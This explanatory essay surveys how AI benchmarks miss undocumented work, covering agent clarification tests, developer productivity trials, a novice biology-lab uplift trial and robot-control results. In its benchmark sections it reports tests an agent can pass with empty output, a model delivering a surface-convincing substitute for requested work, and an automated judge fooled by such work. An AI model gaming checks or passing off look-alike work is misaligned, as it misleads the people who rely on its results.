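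Hua and colleagues call this an *evaluation gap*, because the task states a requirement that the scoring doesn't check. They call a missing requirement a *scope boundary* if neither the task nor the benchmark's claims mention it. In that case, the score remains valid for what the benchmark was meant to measure. The invoice test requires the agent only to report a mismatch, so settling it is outside the test's scope, and the builders were not wrong to leave it out.

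The researchers read the tests for all 25 public APEX-SWE tasks that involve connecting one business system to another. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main output that the source data determined. In 10 they checked some of it, and in 3 they checked none. An agent could therefore alter some of the data in 13 of the 25 tasks and still pass. The researchers confirmed this by running scripts for two of the tasks and judged the others from the code. For one of those two, a script passed all 14 tests after uploading an empty table without ever opening the customer-support system.

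Two researchers coded the 25 tasks separately and agreed on 21. The team discussed the disagreements and clarified the definitions, and a third researcher using those definitions matched the final coding on all 25. This is reassuring, though the team had refined the definitions on those same tasks.

The missing checks tend to be the laborious ones. Ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 produce a collection of records. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that convenience shapes benchmarks. The omissions have little to do with tacit knowledge, since anyone could have written the missing line. In an office, a colleague who received the file would probably open it and notice five people who didn't belong there, without thinking of this as a step in a procedure, whereas an automated test includes only the checks somebody thought to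 write.

The audit covers only the tests, so it doesn't show how often models exploit them. But models do sometimes produce convincing substitutes for the work requested. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a Remote Labor Index project that required realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Judges can catch this only by opening the 3D file.

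The four-part record can miss undocumented work because an auditor can list stated requirements by reading the task but has to think of the unstated ones. In a GDPval task to design a form for assessing grant applicants, Hua and colleagues could add sign-off and archiving because they know grant offices need them. An auditor who had never worked in accounts might fill in the record for the invoice test without thinking of the phone call. Practitioners would probably miss some unstated requirements too, as the surgeons did when they described their own operations.

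### Where the scores stand

In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 6 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects (2.5 per cent) to the required standard. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which built the benchmark with Scale AI, reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

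Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July results, the testers also gave agents up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications and a larger budget. A separate critic agent reviewed each project as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. The gains are real because a firm could do the same, but the October and July scores come from tests run under different conditions.

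On GDPval, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched or beat professionals in 12.5 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 39 per cent about a year later. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47.6 per cent in September 2025. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. That ranking shows which model is ahead, but not how often it matches a professional.

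In autumn 2025, the best score was 47.6 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, although both benchmarks were meant to represent paid computer work. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index's projects take 29 hours on average and often call for 3D models, video or sound. Undocumented work can't explain much of the difference in scores, because both benchmarks give the agent the information it needs.

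### What the gains say about undocumented work

The share of projects on which agents satisfy the judges has risen from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, which is good evidence that models can acquire some judgement that nobody has put into words. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned rubrics because they couldn't specify what made a design acceptable. The rise is what the machine-learning reply to Polanyi predicts, since the internet is full of good and bad examples of logos, floor plans and animations, and a model can learn from them what clients like even if designers can't explain it.

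In July, AI models still seemed to lack some finer judgement. Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the Center for AI Safety thought the rounded prongs holding the stone looked low-effort and unprofessional. That gap may have closed since, and more examples of good rings would probably help.

The scores are much weaker evidence of how well agents do work that depends on information missing from the files. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects with a sufficient brief and excludes those that needed conversation. An agent could therefore complete all 240 projects without asking a client a question. It might be good at asking questions, but the score doesn't measure whether it knows when to ask one.

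A rough calculation shows how much the exclusions could matter. Suppose Upwork's jobs were spread evenly over its 64 categories and agents completed 41.3 per cent of the jobs in the 43 categories the researchers kept. Agents would then complete 28 per cent of all jobs if they failed every job in the other 21 categories, and 61 per cent if they succeeded at every one. The true figure is probably well inside this range, since the dropped categories include programming as well as photography. The researchers also removed projects that needed interaction, which widens the range further, but nobody has published how much of Upwork's work that rule excludes.

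The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game as it runs. Employers therefore can't assume that agents able to complete a 30-hour project will also manage the short, informal parts of a job.

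The gains may also become harder to interpret if developers replace human judges with models to save money. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The Center had tuned the judge to agree with people on earlier models, but it passed far too much work from newer ones. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.25 per cent for human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, against 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center blames the judge's weak grasp of professional software, which better models may solve. Until then, an automated score could rise because agents had learned to produce work that looks right on the surface.

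OpenAI said in 2025 that later versions of GDPval would involve more interaction and more ambiguous tasks. To test whether a model can do the clerk's job, a benchmark builder would have to leave the answer out of the files and give the model someone to phone.

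## Experiments on missing context

Several research groups have built tests of this kind. They take a task with a full briefing, delete part of the briefing and measure how much worse a model does. Some also provide a simulated client, usually a second AI model that has the full briefing and answers questions about it.

A model that hasn't been given all the context needs three separate abilities. First, it has to notice that something is missing, which is easy to fail at. In the air-filter case, the clerk's invoice, purchase order and receipt looked like a complete set, and anyone who took them at face value would have refused to pay. Second, if the missing fact is somewhere in the files, the model has to find it, as the clerk might have found old e-mails showing that this buyer adds to orders by phone. Third, if only a person knows the fact, the model has to ask a question that gets the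 answer.

### GDPval with shorter prompts

GDPval's prompts normally supply all the context for a job. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 per cent of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to look in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Professionals graded GPT-5's work, and the model did worse on the short prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's published 39 per cent.

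The shortened prompts left out both facts that GPT-5 could have found, such as which spreadsheet held a figure, and preferences it could only guess, such as the layout a client likes. It had nobody to ask. The professionals whose work it was compared with presumably knew the whole job, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same short prompt would have hurt a person's work. It also covers only one model, which is now old.

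The short prompts may not be more realistic than the original ones either. Professionals who graded GDPval rated 89 per cent of the original prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and 8 per cent as underspecified. But the graders were judging finished briefings, and in the clerk's case nobody could have written one before the clerk made the calls.

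### Asking the client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to letting a model ask someone for missing information. It adapts 100 software projects from Upwork jobs that each paid the freelancer at least $4,000. An AI agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. The researchers also tested two of the weaker models with the complete requirements and no client.

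| Model | No client | Client to question | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's loss and 52 per cent of GLM-5.3 Flash's. The scores without a client probably exaggerate how badly an uninformed freelancer would do. The tests require the software to start in a particular way and take inputs in a particular form, so an agent that guessed these wrongly would fail even if its software was otherwise good.

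The simulated client is also unusually helpful. It is given every requirement, and another model checks each of its replies for accuracy before the agent sees it. Real clients forget things, contradict themselves and may not know what they want until they see it. Li and colleagues took the requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers, so the test also omits anything settled in an unrecorded call.

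After each agent had questioned the client, a separate copy of it took a quiz on what the client wanted. Across nine models, the quiz answers were wrong for only 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained, although some others were incomplete. This suggests that agents lose more by not asking than by misunderstanding the client's answers.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from existing benchmarks and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. On 100 tasks that involved using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every full version at least once in three tries. It completed 47 per cent of the shortened versions alone and 78 per cent when it could question a simulated user. The recovery to 78 per cent is more informative than the initial drop, which is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose half of the shortened versions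 for the reason that agents had always failed them in trial runs.

Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 92 per cent of tasks after the researchers deleted background, such as jargon or business logic, but on only 37 per cent after they deleted a specific rule, such as a threshold or a deadline. The background group seems to have contained only about a dozen tasks. Still, the gap is what one would expect if models learn the general habits of a trade from text but can't guess what one client decided.

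Agents also ask fewer questions when they think the user doesn't want them. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some trials that the user was sitting with it, ready to help, and in others that the user was a busy executive. It asked the patient user 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking questions raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the patient user and by 16.7 with the executive. An office that discourages interruptions may get worse work from its agents.

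According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), an agent's question about the goal of a task loses almost all its value once the agent is 10 per cent of the way through, whereas a question about inputs, such as which file to use, stays useful until about halfway. Human freelancers seem to get most of their answers early. In the conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the client's first message emerged in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, perhaps because nobody had thought of them yet.

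### Noticing the gap

SWE-Clar's agents have instructions to ask about missing details, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would notice the gaps themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately, using 500 reports of software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. GPT-4o wrote a vague version of each report, and agents got either the full or the vague version at random. One prompt told them they could ask questions if anything was unclear, and another told them that asking was critical to success.

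| Model | Prompt | Vague reports where it didn't ask | Full reports where it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 rarely missed a vague report under the strong prompt, but only because it asked questions about nearly every report. Claude Sonnet 4 could distinguish vague reports from full ones fairly well once the prompt encouraged it to ask questions. When the researchers required it to ask, it reached 89 per cent of its success rate on the full reports, so its trouble under the neutral prompt was not mainly an inability to ask good questions.

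The test may count some sensible behaviour as failure, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked for questions only in the first three turns. They did this because models that start without asking rarely ask later. But they also found that the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, which asked for some things it could have looked up.

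Models may also have known some of the answers already. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some of the benchmark's tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to pass when the tests required something the task hadn't specified. A model that remembers the fix has less need to ask for missing information, but it couldn't rely on such memories when working in a private office.

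An agent that doesn't ask about missing context may still have noticed the gap, and it can carry on while stating what it has assumed. A clerk who pays the invoice with a note, "assuming the extra 20 were a phone order", at least lets a colleague object. *AgentHabit* (2026) has separate categories for agents that ask and wait, ask while proceeding, proceed with a flagged assumption, or treat the assumption as fact. The last is the most dangerous, and vague wording seems to encourage it. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because agents often guessed confidently and wrongly.

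Researchers have tried to detect missing context automatically. ClarifyGPT has a model write several versions of a program and asks the user about points where they behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this produces many unnecessary questions, while agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary ones. Its method, which keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does, gave the best balance with all four models tested. Comparing drafts also misses gaps when every draft makes the same assumption. If every draft of the clerk's decision rejected the invoice, the comparison would not prompt anyone to phone the supplier.

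### KWBench and problems that nobody names

A model can also miss the point of a task when it has all the facts. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), published in April, collects 223 professional tasks, most of them from real incidents, in which the obvious reading of the request is usually wrong. In one, the model has to write a performance improvement plan for a talented engineer whose behaviour has driven colleagues out. The files mention, without emphasis, that the engineer once sued an employer for wrongful dismissal and is the only person who looks after three critical systems. Maloo thinks this plan may end up in court, so its goals mustn't depend on the cooperation of colleagues, whom the engineer could then blame. Every leading model wrote an ordinary plan and scored zero.

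Maloo worked to remove hints from the files. For example, one contract review had described some terms as "surprisingly loose", and Maloo replaced the comment with the terms themselves. Each task has five mandatory criteria, and a model that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise the score is

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares it meets of two further lists, one for depth and one for excellence. Gemini 3 Flash judges each criterion separately. Maloo ran each of 16 models three times and reported its best run. These are the top six:

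| Model | Tasks passed | Mean score, all tasks | Mean score, passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 22.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 17.7% | 84.1% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 20.4% | 16.8% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 12.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 14.9% | 12.1% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.3% | 11.3% | 78.7% |

The models did similar work once they understood the problem, but they differed in which problems they understood. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed 82 tasks between them, but only 26 of those were passed by both. There were 107 tasks that no model passed. Claude Opus 4.6 still met about 60 per cent of the depth criteria on the tasks it failed, so a manager skimming the result might well have been satisfied.

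The models' most common failure was taking people at their word. In one task, a sales executive who beats the quota by 14 per cent every quarter presents a gloomy market forecast to justify keeping the quota flat. The models negotiated politely, and none asked whether the executive had chosen the data to protect a bonus. In another, a company pays its staff for finding bugs, and bug reports rise by 316 per cent. The models praised the scheme, although developers were finding 67 per cent of the bugs in code they had written. In a third, the seller of a company shows a prospective buyer a suspiciously flawless set of records. Every model checked the records, but none asked what the seller had left out.

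Maloo suggests that this comes partly from training on human preferences, which may reward agreeable answers, and partly from the training text. Business writing is full of advice on working together, but people seldom write down their suspicion that a consultant wants a second contract. If the training text is part of the cause, this is a familiar kind of undocumented work, which experienced staff discuss in person but leave out of memos. Maloo hasn't tested either explanation.

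KWBench has no human scores, so nobody knows how many experienced managers would pass. Requiring all five criteria is severe. A model that met each one 77 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 27 per cent of tasks, close to the best score in the table. AI models drafted the criteria and Maloo made the final selection. Good lawyers might disagree about some of them, such as the ban on using colleagues' feedback in the engineer's plan. Maloo reports that the models can explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, but did not rerun the tasks with a hint, so some models may have recognised the problem but been unable to solve it.

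### Developers who already know the code

The clearest field evidence comes from a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, each lasting about two hours. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

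With AI, the tasks took 19 per cent longer (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20 per cent.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) considered 20 possible explanations for the trial's result and judged five likely to have contributed. These were the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliability (developers accepted less than 44 per cent of its suggestions), and unwritten knowledge of the code. One developer explained that the model didn't know about an odd case that required keeping a particular line for compatibility with older versions.

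METR's evidence that unwritten knowledge contributed to the slowdown with AI tools is mostly comments from developers. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well, which fits this explanation, but an expert who already knows the solution also has less to gain from any assistant, however well informed. METR did not test whether giving the AI the missing knowledge would remove the slowdown.

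Later work on coding agents suggests that the weakness the developers complained about is real. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) lists what an agent ought to establish before changing a program and measures how much of it the agent establishes. Claude Code covered 80 per cent of the points about where to make a change, 65 per cent of those about how to make it, and 42 per cent of those about constraints and checks. OpenAI's Codex covered only 42 per cent of the points about how the code was organised. Much of this information is in the files, but often only as a pattern that long-standing developers already know and a newcomer has to spot.

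METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

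The true gains were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that the study design no longer worked and began changing it. The developers' projects are unlikely to have become much better documented in a few months, so the change in results suggests either that unwritten knowledge had not been the main obstacle or that newer models were better at working it out from the code.

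### More code than releases

AI can also speed up coding without a proportional increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

Undocumented work could explain part of this gap. Before a release, people have to decide what is worth building, settle disagreements about it and judge whether it is ready, and much of this happens in conversation. AI that writes code faster does little to help with these steps, and may add to this work by producing more code to discuss.

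But the figures fit simpler explanations too. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours, 36 of them writing code. A 180 per cent rise in coding speed reduces those 36 hours to 13, so the release takes 77 hours and the team can make 30 per cent more releases. The other 64 hours could be meetings, or just as easily written code reviews and testing, which leave good records. Companies may also release on a fixed schedule and put more into each version. Coding activity may overstate the work done if AI encourages people to save many small changes, and some of the extra code may be for tools that people keep to themselves. Downloads depend on how much software people want, which AI doesn't necessarily increase.

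Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how developers spent the hours they saved. Undocumented work would be a good explanation if they spent them in meetings or waiting for colleagues to decide things, but not if they spent them reading each other's code.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models are better at getting information by asking for it, at least when instructed to. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra delivered 67 per cent of SWE-Clar's projects, Claude Opus 5 delivered 63 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 delivered 60 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna delivered 49 per cent. Models that delivered more projects also tended to score higher on the quiz, where GPT-6 Astra got 87.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra may have had some advantage, because Li and colleagues used it to help write the tasks, tests and reference answers.

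GPT-6 Astra's remaining 33 failures could come from missing information or from the difficulty of the programming. Only two weaker models received complete requirements, and they still failed 25 and 29 of the 100 projects. GPT-6 Astra would probably fail fewer with complete requirements, so some of its 33 failures are probably due to things it didn't learn from the client.

There is less evidence that models have become better at noticing gaps. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no questions about 81 per cent of vague reports and Sonnet 4 asked none about 44 per cent, but both models are now old. The October 2026 *CONTRA* tests included the much newer GPT-5.5 and still found that choosing an agent's questions for it helped. KWBench's scores come from early 2026, and newer models may well do better.

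Firms can tell their current agents to check for missing information before starting. The strong prompt more than halved the number of needed questions that Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask, and it also reduced the number of unnecessary ones. It had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, so a firm would have to test the instruction on its own agents, preferably with a few old cases where the paperwork turned out to be incomplete.

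## Tests of physical and laboratory skill

The clerk in the air-filter case lacked a fact that someone could have supplied in one sentence. Laboratory work also takes steady hands and the ability to notice when something looks wrong, which are harder to teach in writing. AI developers still often use written questions to judge how much practical help a model could give in a laboratory. In the largest experiment on this, models from mid-2025 helped beginners much less than their test scores suggested.

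### A written test that experts mostly fail

The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. According to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, which are meant to be impossible to answer with a web search. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, got 43.8 per cent right, compared with 22.1 per cent for the average expert. The experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The model scored higher than 94 per cent of the experts on those questions.

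The virologists got nearly four in five of the questions wrong, even though they do this work for a living. In their own laboratories they can try something, see what happens and ask a colleague, so the test probably measures only part of what makes them competent.

The Center says the questions require tacit knowledge, but a question with a written answer can only cover what someone has put into words. The test therefore can't cover physical skill directly. Most of what it covers is probably what Collins calls relational knowledge, which laboratories pass on in conversation and seldom publish.

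Models' lead over experts also depends on the questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, on which humans averaged 40 per cent. All the models still scored higher, but the same model score is a smaller lead over 40 per cent than over 22 per cent.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* took the 2025 results as a sign that public AI systems could turn amateurs into capable threats. That conclusion also assumes that amateurs can carry out a model's advice.

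### 153 beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included o3 and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations.

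The participants spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Three of their five tasks formed a core set that was a simplified model of the process for producing a virus. They worked alone and received a goal for each task but no instructions. The researchers blocked e-mail and messaging, so nobody could consult an expert the way Collins's laser builders did by phone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

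Hong and colleagues' main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. The last column of the table gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
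| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.03 |

The main result shows no advantage for AI, but the trial had only nine successes, too few to establish much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than that. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

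The secondary results mostly favour AI. Among regular attenders, the AI group did better at growing cells. The difference was statistically significant, but it was one of about ten comparisons, and one in ten could easily look significant by chance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis of all the tasks pooled together, added afterwards, estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect and weak evidence for a small one.

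Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think that it helped less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Perhaps it is easier to learn a movement by watching someone do it than by reading a description, however good.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

Tacit knowledge seems to be part of the reason the beginners in the trial couldn't do the work, even though the models had the relevant knowledge. But the results for growing cells are evidence against this explanation. People had expected that task to be hard to learn without a mentor, because it depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it.

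In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with others at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND to re-examine one of the core tasks. The task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which needed only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, so laboratory skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

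The participants' notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials, only some of them right, and that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked, and the 12 successes are 41 per cent of those, rather than 21 per cent of 56. The request records were accurate, but they didn't show what people did next.

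The 41 per cent figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Hands-on skill very likely mattered too, since 17 of the 29 still failed. But a good part of the failure came from bad advice on a question that a model could in principle have answered perfectly.

This helps explain how o3 could do so well on the virology test but help so little here. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language and included the relevant details. Beginners leave things out and may not recognize a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. In Hong's trial, people who used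 the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice with a chatbot wasn't enough to make up for the weaknesses of the models or the prompts.

A government that relied on the written test in 2025 would have overestimated what an untrained person could do with a chatbot, while one that relies on the trial today may underestimate it. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity officials against counting on inexperience as a safeguard, because some kinds of misuse might need only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which helped write the virology test, so they can be expected to take the knowledge it tests seriously. But the trial doesn't contradict them, since its beginners often picked up a basic skill within weeks.

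### How developers use these tests

Written tests remain common in developers' risk assessments. Epoch AI lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the three public tests that developers use most often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) presents the model's score on this test as a measure of practical knowledge. The score covers only the questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1 per cent, and the report warns against treating it as a score on the whole test. SecureBio ran its own benchmarks on GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before the model's release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but finds mixed changes from earlier models, with no clear jump.

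OpenAI has also begun to test more than knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't have read the answers. In another exercise, by the outside firm Sequitur Research, the model tries to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own. This is closer to real laboratory work, but a simulated experiment goes wrong only in ways its programmers anticipated.

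Trials with people at a lab bench are much rarer. Hong and colleagues describe earlier ones, including one by Anthropic in 2025, as small (ten people at most) or short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, partly funded their own trial. Such trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Before the eight-week trial ended, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the results came out six months later. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is about a preprint on how far biosecurity benchmarks are from measuring real-world risk. Developers could narrow that gap by repeating a small, standard version of the trial with each new generation of models, though it would still cost far more than a set of questions.

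Some newer tests draw on the everyday records of laboratories. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An AI agent gets the records that existed at the time, chooses the next experiment, and is scored on criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge, so their trouble resembled that of the models that failed to spot the real problem in KWBench. However, the laboratories may not always have made the best choice, and an agent with a better idea would lose marks.

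OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data. OpenAI notes that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of ordinary laboratory work. Reading data is also only part of laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

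### Language models driving robots

A model that controls a robot doesn't need a beginner to carry out its advice. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head through ten tasks, such as playing a tune on a toy piano and loading a dishwasher. A model practised each task five times, then attempted it ten times in rooms with a different layout and lighting. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice, so whatever it learned from practice was written down, unlike the skill of Polanyi's cyclist.

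GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model succeeded every time at walking to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra also never failed at the piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack.

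Laundry can be harder for a robot than playing the piano, because a shirt can lie in any number of shapes and a piano's keys are fixed. The scoring was also lenient in places. An attempt at the piano succeeded if the last keys pressed matched the melody, even if earlier notes were wrong. A robot watering plants could spill up to a fifth of the water and still succeed.

Real robots have to deal with friction, worn parts and poor light that a simulation can only approximate. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot. According to the Chinese technology publication 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent of attempts at 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot and to spread out a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt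 in all 143 valid attempts.

These scores depend partly on the controls a model is given, so a new controller could change a score even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but did much better when they supervised a controller already trained for movement.

Even so, robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent over the previous year. Two language models now lead Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

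People have also been wrong about which skills need human-like senses. In Scientific American's *He built the ultest test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence trained on more demonstrations and did both using only cameras. This agrees with Collins's view that machines can acquire somatic tacit knowledge, or physical skill, in a different way from humans.

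### Ninety-six per cent on a factory line

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable so far. The result that drew the most attention was a 96 per cent success rate in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed.

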